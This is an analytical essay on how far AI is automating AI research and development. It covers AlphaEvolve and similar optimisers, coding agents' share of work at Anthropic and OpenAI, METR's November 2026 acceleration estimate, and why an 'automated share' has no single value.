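A year later, Google engineers were regularly using AlphaEvolve to design TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, it had also found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small, fast memory. Such work had previously taken people months. The update quotes Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describing a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the next generation of TPUs, but it doesn't say how much the circuit improved the chip. It also gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, which would best show whether the loop is getting stronger.

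Meta built a similar system for its own range of chips. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made production workloads between 1.25 and 17 times as fast and cut development time from weeks to hours. The average speedup is hard to guess from such a wide range, and the 17-fold gain may be due as much to slow earlier code as to the new system.

Gains on a whole training process can be much larger than Gemini's 1 percent. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), a post promoting the product, reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines with AlphaEvolve, which tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks. The larger gain makes sense because Klarna let AlphaEvolve change much of the pipeline instead of one rule in one kernel, and Klarna's code had probably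 had less expert attention than Google's. However, a company can make the easy improvements to neglected code only once.

Other developers have tried to focus the search on the kernels that matter most. The survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) describes AutoKernel, a system that first measures where a model spends its time and then works on those kernels. *LLM4LLM* (2026) describes a system that optimizes kernels for the specific program that will run them, since a kernel that does well on a benchmark may make little difference in real use.

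The method has also spread beyond the largest companies. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a free system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

People still have to supply the starting program and the evaluator, and writing a good evaluator can be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that it took them significant effort over many months to discover which constraints and scoring rules led to valid solutions. If the scoring leaves out something important, the search will favor programs that neglect it. At the software company JetBrains, engineers still choose the benchmark, review the code and decide whether to release it, according to its director of engineering.

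### Drexler's distributed self-improvement

Drexler sees all these tools as parts of one process. In his account, thousands of specialized tools each make some part of AI research easier, people combine them, and the research produces better tools. He considers this a form of recursive self-improvement that is already happening, and he rejects the older picture in which a single AI system rewrites itself until it becomes superintelligent. He thinks the only open question about automating AI research as a whole is when it will happen.

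The cases above support much of Drexler's description. Automatic differentiation, better kernels and hyperparameter search all made experiments easier or cheaper, and none of them required a system that understood AI research as a whole. AlphaEvolve connects two parts of the process directly, because a Gemini model helped speed up Gemini's training. Drexler also accepts that relaxing a single bottleneck brings only a small gain, as happened with the kernel.

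Drexler's definition of recursive improvement is broad enough to cover the older tools as well. FORTRAN helped McCarthy and Gelernter with their AI programs in 1958, and chip design software helped produce the processors that later networks ran on. If these count, recursive improvement has been going on for nearly seventy years, and we can't tell from its existence whether progress is about to speed up. We would need to know how strong the feedback loop is, which Drexler doesn't measure.

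He adds that breaking all the bottlenecks "would mean a revolution". This is hard to dispute, but people who expect slower progress doubt that all of them will be broken. So far, each tool has left or created other work for people. Researchers stopped deriving gradients and spent more time choosing models. When frameworks supplied the common GPU code, some engineers specialized in the kernels that were still too slow. When AlphaEvolve began tuning those kernels, someone had to write evaluators. This is the "expanding pie" that Toner and colleagues describe and list among the signs to watch for inside AI companies.

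Drexler would reply that coordinating the tools is "itself a task", which AI can also learn. He argues that language models can already understand requests, use other tools and judge the results. No compiler or framework could do this. If language models become good enough at it, they could also write the evaluators and choose the next project, and the pattern would end.

*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to Drexler's work, lists important questions that he says little about. One is when people would want AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, even if specialized tools could do the job. Another is how much power will end up with the few companies that can afford the largest models. The second question affects how reassuring his account is. Any one company would struggle to speed up a process that depends on thousands of tools and many independent groups.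 But a company that owned the models, the chips and the search software could run most of that process internally, as Google already does on a small scale with AlphaEvolve.

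## AI coding agents inside AI companies

A coding agent is a language model that can read a company's code, edit files, run programs and correct its own mistakes, sometimes working for hours on a single request. It does a much wider range of work than AlphaEvolve. Anthropic and OpenAI use coding agents throughout their research and publish figures on how much of the work the agents do.

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code, but until the autumn the company's public estimates of the resulting speedup stayed below twofold. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Days later Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for dramatic acceleration.

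### Lines of merged code

The figure of more than 80 percent comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. It is Claude's share of the lines of code that Anthropic merges into production, meaning the shared code that its products and systems run on. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

Anthropic's leaders had earlier given a figure of 90 percent or more, but that included scripts and experimental code. The narrower count of merged code probably understates Claude's share, because the company's records omit some of Claude's work and other software generates some of the remaining lines. By November 2026 the share of merged code had also passed 90 percent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) traces that figure to Anthropic's announcement of the models Claude Fable 5.2 and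 Claude Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic also reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

Claude's share of merged code could have risen to 80 or 90 percent mainly because Anthropic was merging far more code, even if the amount from other sources hardly fell. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and 800 in 2026. If Claude wrote 80 percent of the 800, the other 160 lines came from elsewhere, which is more than the engineer's entire output in 2024. At 90 percent, 80 lines came from elsewhere. This calculation is rough, because the company-wide share may not apply exactly to a typical engineer's output, and some of the remaining lines came from other software or from Claude without the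 company recording it.

Some of the additional code does jobs that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says this work wouldn't otherwise have happened, so the four years aren't a real saving, and neither is the $7.7 billion that ITRS calculated as the cost of designing a 2011 chip with 1990 methods.

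### Agent workdays and human review

In November 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's *Research Acceleration: The Jagged Frontier*. Agents therefore accounted for 85 percent of the combined workdays.

This measures effort, and agents can work a lot without achieving much. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If every hour that an agent runs counts as an hour of work, this project used 110,000 eight-hour workdays, or more than 400 years of one person's work, and the total would have been the same if the agents had failed.

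Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. It found that Claude's sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond. In a 100-minute session, Claude would work for 20 minutes and wait for 80. An infinitely fast Claude would cut the session to 80 minutes, making it only 1.25 times as fast, while instant human replies would make it five times as fast. People can run several sessions at once, so waiting slows their overall work less than it slows a single session. Still, Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organization Apollo Research expect competition to push companies to give AI the steps that people now do.

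Companies have already handed most of the checking to AI. AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity each week, and people review about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two of every thousand records they check, so they must check between 50 and 100 million a week. By this count, AI does more than 99.999 percent of the reviewing. Anthropic could never have hired enough people to read 50 million records a week, so most of this work exists only because agents produce so much to check.

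### Epoch AI's task list and the 26 percent

Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to the company's *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*, by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright. This is Anthropic's broadest figure, covering research as well as code.

The word "led" refers to a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. O\*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, and economists use it to estimate which jobs a new technology might affect. Its entry for computer researchers is too vague for tracking AI research. For example, one listed task is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an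 AI engineer does.

Epoch AI's researchers made their own list of more than sixty tasks, in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category "Run", for example, covers watching training runs for problems, keeping large groups of computers working and keeping the service to users reliable. The researchers split a task if they thought AI might automate two parts of it at very different times. They used their own judgment to rate how far current AI automated each task.

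| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Helps now and then, for example by looking things up | Work much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Direct the work and review all of it |
| 3 ("collaborates") | Does large parts of the task | Direct it closely, make the decisions and join the parts together |
| 4 ("leads") | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
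| 5 ("autonomous") | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

Anthropic puts more than 90 percent of its AI research and development at level 3 or above. It doesn't claim level 5 for any part of the work it measured. So if 26 percent was at level 4, at least 64 percent was at level 3.

Distinguishing level 3 from level 4 takes judgment, and Anthropic relied largely on its own models to make the ratings. A rater that was slightly too generous about borderline cases could considerably raise the 26 percent rated level 4. If that share grew from zero because work moved up one level, the average level rose by only about a quarter of a point.

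Pistillo and colleagues point out that a company-wide share also doesn't show how automation is distributed across projects. If Claude led about a quarter of the tasks in every research project, people would still do much of the work in each one. If it led every task in a quarter of the projects and none in the others, the overall share would be the same, but an automated feedback loop could already be running in some projects, with people only supervising.

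Some people extrapolate the share anyway. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Epoch AI hopes that its ratings will eventually support such forecasts, but it says people would need to know which tasks AI must take over to start an intelligence explosion. AI systems might not need to do some of the tasks, such as writing a memo to tell colleagues about a result, because they may have other ways to share it. A list of human tasks could also completely miss progress that AI makes by methods unlike human research.

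### From code to faster research

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to TheZvi. A speedup this small is possible even if AI writes 90 percent of the code. Suppose researchers and engineers spend a quarter of their time writing code, and AI does 90 percent of that work without taking any of their time. This saves 22.5 percent of their time, and by Amdahl's law they work about 1.3 times as fast. If writing code takes only 15 percent of their time, they work about 1.16 times as fast.

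The real gain could be smaller because people also have to instruct the agents and check their work. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown. Faster coding also doesn't shorten an experiment that has to run on thousands of chips for a week.

In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR asked what the eightfold rise in merged code implies about researchers' productivity. He pointed out that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. If each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, and writing it takes as long as everything else combined, then even instant coding would let people do only twice as much research, which would need only twice as much code.

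Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, so their work can't fit that description. Perhaps much of the additional code had little value, or perhaps code was replacing other work. A team that once thought carefully about which of ten designs to build can now build all ten and compare them. It gets more out of its time, but not ten times as much, because it still ends up with one good design.

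A common assumption in economics allows for this kind of partial replacement. If coding used to take a share *a* of people's time, and they now produce eight times as much code while doing the same amount of other work, their research output rises by a factor of 8 to the power *a*. That is about 1.7 if *a* is a quarter and 2.8 if it is a half. We can't tell from the amount of code alone which assumption is closest to the truth. Kwa warns that his assumptions and conclusion are his own, that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked his math but no second person did.

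Anthropic's employees give much higher estimates. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 people on its research teams was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because earlier METR research had found that developers' estimates of such gains can be too high. By October, employees using the most capable internal model put the gain at about twelvefold, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

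The October figure came mainly from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed isn't the same as the company's. Even if the answers were right, the company might gain far less. For example, if 55 percent of the work that determines its pace became twelve times faster and the rest didn't change, it would progress only about twice as fast.

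### METR's assessment in November

METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, trying to measure the company's pace of AI R&D directly. They examined internal test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5.

The main evidence that METR could publish is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic uses its own version of an index from Epoch AI. METR compared how fast the index has risen since October 2025 with its earlier pace. If it used to rise 10 points a year, a speedup of 1.9 means that it now rises 19 points a year.

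| Calculation | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range from different ways of analyzing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the speedup. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speedup to the use of AI in research, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Employees told METR that AI was mostly helping human researchers and making few fully autonomous contributions, but METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon grow.

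The overall estimate covers only tasks with clear goals and easily checked answers. AI companies can train models on such tasks more easily than on work like choosing a research direction, so the index may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. METR also says that progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make any later pace look fast. But the estimate could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

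People outside Anthropic couldn't easily have noticed the change. TheZvi writes that the released models alone fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the pace otherwise the same as before. The continued speedup appears only when the unreleased models are included. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical report published with the model, had given a speedup of 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer internal models.

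Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning either. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to interpret much of it. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing exactly what is driving the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. He says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

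METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes it as the point at which AI-assisted research makes AI capabilities improve twice as fast. The threshold therefore depends on the speed of progress, not on how much of the code or research AI does.

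In August, Anthropic's public risk report described a significant speedup from AI, but less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

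The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, put the speedup at 1.5 or more. Anthropic's position then changed within about a week in November:

- On November 2 it amended the prospectus for its stock market listing to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 9 it published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which said this model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
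- On November 10 it amended the prospectus again. It had now decided that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

Zinner thinks the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. But this makes the threshold hard to use as a measurement. Anthropic relied partly on a forecast when it declared the threshold met, and outsiders can't check that forecast against any model they can use.

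METR's estimates are too uncertain to show whether AI alone has doubled the pace. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8, but the uncertainty in both estimates is much larger than the 0.2 gap. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who has compared the assessment with Anthropic's policy, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic has since delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, and recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no safety incident caused the training delay, which gave staff time to improve security. He also said AI models still couldn't build their successors without people, but might be able to "in the near future".

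The November reports weaken one part of the comparison with older tools. Until the autumn, people could say that AI wrote most of the code at one company and that, by the company's own public estimate, the pace of progress had still less than doubled. They can no longer say this with much confidence, although a single doubling is still far from a research explosion.

### How a compiler would score

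A compiler could have matched several of these figures. By 1958, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the instructions for the IBM 704. Compilers and similar software still produce nearly all the machine instructions that Anthropic's computers run, whether a person or Claude wrote the source code. Each FORTRAN statement produced seven machine instructions, but the cost of each debugged instruction fell only fourfold. Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code is close to FORTRAN's sevenfold increase in instructions and overstates productivity in a similar way.

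A good compiler would score badly on OpenAI's measure, machine workdays per human workday, because it finishes quickly. The FORTRAN team's example program took the programmer four hours to write and the compiler six minutes to translate. The compiler would have scored much higher if it had taken four days. A company could easily reach 5.7 by running many slow compilers all night.

Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, while still passing all the original checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. An optimizing compiler could also speed up the program somewhat, but it couldn't redesign the method of calculation as freely as Claude can.

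On Epoch AI's scale, a compiler would get a 5 for translating source code, a higher level than Anthropic claims for Claude on any of the work it measured. But it would get a 0 for watching a training run or deciding which experiment to run next, so its overall share would depend on how much of the list was translation. Claude reached level 3 or above on more than 90 percent of a very mixed body of work, which no compiler could have done.

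A compiler can also double output. By Backus's figures, FORTRAN let a computer center solve 1.6 to 2.3 times as many problems for the same money. But compilers didn't double the pace at which compilers themselves improved. Scott estimated that compiler optimization brought gains of only 3 to 5 percent a year over several decades. METR, by contrast, found that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before and attributed most of the change to the company's use of those models. If METR is right, this is the clearest difference between Claude and a compiler in all the figures.

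There is also some evidence that Claude is starting to choose what to work on, which a compiler can't do. In one Anthropic project, Claude agents investigated whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, as they do for AlphaEvolve, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

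Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgment on a smaller scale. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model as better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments in which the researcher had chosen well, it rated the model's suggestion as better only about 20 percent of the time.

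## Does an automated share have a definite value?

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 and led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, while compilers still produced nearly all the machine instructions. These figures don't conflict, because they measure different things. But they don't establish a single share of the work that machines do, and there may not be one.

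### One program and three tools

Suppose a program takes 100 hours to produce by hand, and a compiler cuts coding time to a tenth and debugging time to half. The compiler doesn't change how long the programmer spends deciding what to compute.

| Task | Hours by hand | Hours with a compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to compute | 20 | 20 |
| Coding | 60 | 6 |
| Debugging | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 36 |

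How much of the programming has the compiler automated? There are at least three correct answers:

- 100 percent of the instructions, because the compiler writes every one.
- 64 percent of the original hours.
- 0 percent of the tasks the programmer does now. The programmer still writes statements, looks for mistakes and decides what to compute, and the compiler does none of this.

The change in productivity is easier to state. If the programs stay the same, the programmer produces about 2.8 times as many programs in a given time (100/36).

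Now suppose a second and a third tool each cut the remaining hours to 36 percent again. The second tool has to bring the total down to 13 hours, but deciding alone takes 20, so speeding up coding and debugging isn't enough. It has to take over some work that the programmer used to think of as deciding, such as choosing a method of calculation.

| | Hours per program | Share of the original hours removed | Productivity compared with the start |
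|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 100 | 0% | 1 |
| After the compiler | 36 | 64% | 2.8 times |
| After the second tool | 13 | 87% | 7.7 times |
| After the third tool | 4.7 | 95% | 21 times |

In this example, the share of hours removed is another way of expressing productivity. If the share is s, productivity is 1 / (1 − s) times its original level. Going from 0 to 64 percent multiplies productivity by about 2.8, and so does going from 87 to 95 percent. A few points therefore make a much larger difference near the top of the scale. At 99 percent, productivity would be 100 times its original level.

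The table gives no dates. If the three tools take 45 years to arrive, productivity grows by about 7 percent a year. If they take three years, productivity nearly triples every year. Assuming smooth growth, a rule requiring a pause when the automated share reaches 90 percent would take effect after about 34 years in the slow case and a little over two in the fast one. Someone who knew only that the share had reached 90 percent couldn't tell which case they were in. Growth doesn't accelerate in either case, so even the fast one isn't a research explosion yet.

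### Dividing the work into tasks

The choice of unit makes a large difference for AI agents too. Measured by running time, OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem came to more than 400 years of one person's labor. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years just to read the 130 billion tokens the agents produced. The agents would therefore get credit for far more of the work if it were measured in tokens rather than hours.

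The answer also depends on how finely someone divides the work. Suppose a task in the first example counts as automated only if the compiler does all of it. With a list of three tasks, the compiler has automated nothing, because the programmer still spends some time on each. But someone could split coding into writing formulas (6 hours) and translating them into instructions (54 hours), and split debugging into finding mistakes in the translation (10 hours) and in the method (10 hours).

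| Task list | Tasks fully automated | Share by number of tasks | Share by original hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding, coding and debugging | 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Coding and debugging each split in two | 2 of 5 | 40% | 64% |
| Translation split again into choosing instructions, assigning memory cells and writing digits | 4 of 7 | 57% | 64% |

Once the list separates what the compiler does from what it doesn't do, splitting it further changes the automated share of tasks but not the automated share of hours. Someone who wanted a higher share of tasks could keep splitting translation, which the compiler does, into smaller steps.

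Economists have run into the same problem when forecasting the automation of jobs. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026) contrasts two estimates for the United States. Frey and Osborne judged whole occupations and put 47 percent of jobs at high risk of automation. Arntz and colleagues looked at individual tasks and got 9 percent. Rating an occupation as a whole can hide some of its tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, may spend most of the day on calculations that software could do, but also has to question a client about a missing receipt.

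Epoch AI's rule for splitting tasks is sensible, but it makes the list depend on the researchers' guesses about when AI will automate each part. The researchers also divided tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, more finely because people disagree about them. This gives those tasks more weight in a simple count. The researchers considered arranging the list by stages of model development instead, but then writing code for experiments would have appeared several times.

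The automated share also depends on how tasks are weighted. In a report on how people use Claude, Anthropic calculated how much of various occupations Claude could perform, and the results changed when it accounted for how often Claude succeeded and how important each task was. Suppose a job has two tasks, and Claude succeeds 90 percent of the time at one and 30 percent at the other. Claude covers 100 percent of the tasks if we count every task it can attempt, but only 60 percent if we weight them by success. If the harder task is three times as important, the figure drops to 45 percent.

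### Fixed and current task lists

A fixed task list keeps the tasks and weights from a starting date. A current task list contains the tasks people do now, weighted by the time they take. The compiler scores 64 percent on the list from before it arrived and zero on the list from afterward, so the choice of date can affect the score more than anything about the tool.

Economists call a similar difficulty with prices the index-number problem. To measure inflation, a statistician compares the cost of a basket of goods in two years. In the 1870s Étienne Laspeyres proposed using the basket that people bought in the earlier year, and Hermann Paasche proposed using the basket from the later year. People tend to buy more of whatever has become relatively cheap, so the later basket usually shows less inflation. Both calculations are correct, and they differ most when prices and habits change quickly.

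The same thing happens when a tool speeds up one kind of work much more than the rest. Suppose a research team works 100 hours a week, spending 90 hours planning and interpreting experiments and 10 hours drawing ten charts. An AI agent then cuts the time per chart from an hour to six minutes. The team starts making 150 charts a week, which takes 15 hours, and spends the other 85 on planning and interpretation.

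| Work in the comparison | Hours without the agent | Hours with the agent | Productivity gain | Share of hours removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old week: 90 hours of planning and 10 charts | 100 | 91 | 1.1 times | 9% |
| The new week: 85 hours of planning and 150 charts | 235 | 100 | 2.35 times | 57% |

The agent has hardly made a difference on the old week's work, but on the new week's work it has more than doubled productivity and removed over half the hours. Economists often multiply two such gains and take the square root, which here gives about 1.6. This is a reasonable compromise, but it is no more correct than the other calculations.

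Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built its automation index from internal work records, including Slack messages. If Anthropic uses new records for each measurement, the index covers whatever work was going on at the time, and the percentage alone can't explain the rise from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude may have begun to lead work that people were leading in February, or there may have been more work by August of a kind that Claude could lead.

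### Work that exists because it is cheap

The team with the agent would never have spent 150 hours a week drawing charts by hand, so counting all 150 charts at an hour each exaggerates the time the agent saved. But counting only the original ten ignores the other 140, which must be of some use to the team.

If the team chooses sensibly, its choices put bounds on the value of the extra charts. Before the agent arrived, the team chose not to spend an hour on an eleventh chart, so that chart must have been worth less than an hour of its time. The team now spends six minutes on even the last chart, so that chart must be worth at least six minutes. Each extra chart is therefore worth between six minutes and an hour, and all 140 are worth between 14 and 140 hours.

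The larger figures from real companies have similar limits. The $7.7 billion that ITRS calculated for designing a chip with old methods is an upper limit on what the new methods were worth. For Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic, the upper limit is four years of an engineer's time, and the lower limit is roughly what it cost to run Claude and check the results. The true value could be almost anywhere between the two.

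There is no good way to account for such work in a share. Leaving it out understates AI's contribution, while including it at full weight makes the contribution look large simply because AI produces so much. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

The commenter thinks labor acceleration is a better measure. It is how much faster the staff of a company without AI would have to work to make it as useful as a company with AI. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* uses the same idea, so a "3x AI" makes research labor three times as fast. The two companies would still do different work. The commenter points out that people working at triple speed wouldn't write nearly as much code as ordinary people with AI, because writing it by hand would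 still take a lot of work. They would do more of something else, and someone would have to judge whether it was equally valuable.

### Publishing a fixed list

A company can answer the objection that the share is meaningless by publishing the tasks, their weights and the rule for counting a task as automated. The share then has one value, which outsiders with access to the company's records can check. *How close is AI to taking my job*, from Epoch AI, proposes something similar for a single job. It suggests choosing a set of real work tasks and regularly testing how well AI does them, and it starts with its author's own job.

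A fixed list makes "pause at 90 percent" a definite rule. It would also stop a company from lowering its score by finding new work for people, or raising it by having agents produce more of what they already produce.

But the share still depends on which list of tasks is used and when the list was made. Compilers and other tools long ago automated nearly everything on a list of programming tasks from 1950, but the work has changed since then. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect AI research to change in the same way, with people moving toward checking that experiments are well designed and have run correctly. A list from before coding agents existed would give little weight to checking their work, even if people now spent most of their time on it.

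Nor does a definite share determine how fast research goes. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, sets out a model in which the share is only one of three things that matter. The others are how good machines are at the tasks they do and how strongly the remaining tasks hold everything up. In a simplified form of his equation, the gain in progress per dollar is

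1 / ((1 − p) + p/c^r)^(1/r)

Here p is the share of tasks that machines do, and c is the amount of work a dollar buys from machines divided by the amount it buys from people. The number r, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strong the bottlenecks are. When r is 1, research needs every task in a fixed proportion, and the equation becomes Amdahl's law. When r is smaller, researchers can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another, for example by running many cheap experiments instead of carefully choosing a few.

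The table gives the gain when p is 90 percent.

| Work per dollar from machines, compared with people | Strict bottlenecks (r = 1) | Looser bottlenecks (r = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 100 times as much | 9.2 times | 28 times |
| No limit | 10 times | 100 times |

The same 90 percent share is therefore consistent with gains anywhere from 1.4 times to 100 times. Nobody has measured r well for AI research, so even knowing the share exactly would not rule out most of this range.

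In Jones's model, prices can also change the share. Research teams use a machine for a task only if it costs less than a person for the same result. If a person costs $50 for a task and an agent costs $40, the team uses the agent. If a chip shortage raises the agent's price to $60, the team goes back to using a person and the share falls, even though the agent is as capable as before.

### Rating tasks by level

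Compilers and coding agents rarely automate a whole task at once, which is one reason an all-or-nothing count changes so much when someone splits the listed tasks into smaller ones. A scale with several automation levels, like Epoch AI's, also records partial automation.

The developers of an open AI model for mathematics and online search rated their own work in this way. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of research and engineering work on a five-level scale. The team then agreed on a level for each:

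- Level 4 for experimentation and monitoring, and for deployment engineering.
- Level 3 for seven other kinds of work.
- Level 2 for designing the model's architecture and for designing its learning algorithms.

These ratings are much more informative than a percentage. They show that, in the team's own opinion, AI did far more in running experiments than in designing models. But any single share calculated from them still depends on the cutoff. AI had automated 82 percent of the list if the cutoff is level 3, 18 percent if it is level 4, and none of it if it is level 5.

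The average level is exactly 3, but averaging treats every step on the scale as the same size. Moving from level 2 to 3 in designing algorithms would raise the average as much as moving from 4 to 5 in deployment, and there is no reason to expect the two changes to affect progress equally. The nine raters also disagreed. One of their 99 ratings was a 5, although the team placed no kind of work above level 4.

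Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies report levels for each category of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. This would avoid relying on an average and show whether people are still deeply involved anywhere in a project. It would work only if the categories were updated as the work changed. A compiler gets a 5 for translating source code, but that rating drops out of the report once people stop counting translation as part of programming.

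### Complete automation

Someone could accept that 90 percent is vague and still think that 100 percent is clear. If people do none of the research, the automated share is 100 percent on any fixed list of tasks, however finely the tasks are divided and however they are weighted. Clark's forecast for the end of 2028 is about the 100 percent case.

Complete automation is easier to define than 90 percent automation, but the definition still depends on which work is counted. AI might do all the work inside a research company while people ran the power stations and made the chips. Chan and colleagues mention a broader measure, the network-adjusted capital share, which tracks how far a process could sustain itself without human labor anywhere in its supply chain. By that measure, a company with no human researchers could still be far from fully automated.

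Cost also matters. *A breakdown of AI capability levels* defines a type of AI that would make human thinking obsolete as a form of labor. Such an AI must outperform top experts at virtually every task they could do remotely, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost. A commenter on the post suggests that this might require much more than automating AI research, because the system would have to match people even at things like vision. "Everything" can therefore mean all AI research, all remote work or all work of any kind, and AI may automate these at very different times.

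Even with a clear endpoint, a figure of 99 percent doesn't show whether the last step will take a day or twenty years. A commenter on the forum thread *I think the gap between AI R&D being 99% automatable* gives the example of conveyancing, the legal work of transferring a house to a new owner. The commenter thinks it is already more than 99 percent automatable, and simple algorithms already carry out the transaction itself. People still do much of the rest, partly because businesses are slow to cut staff and employees don't want to lose their jobs. The delay may be shorter at AI companies, which have much stronger reasons to hurry.

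### What a rising series can show

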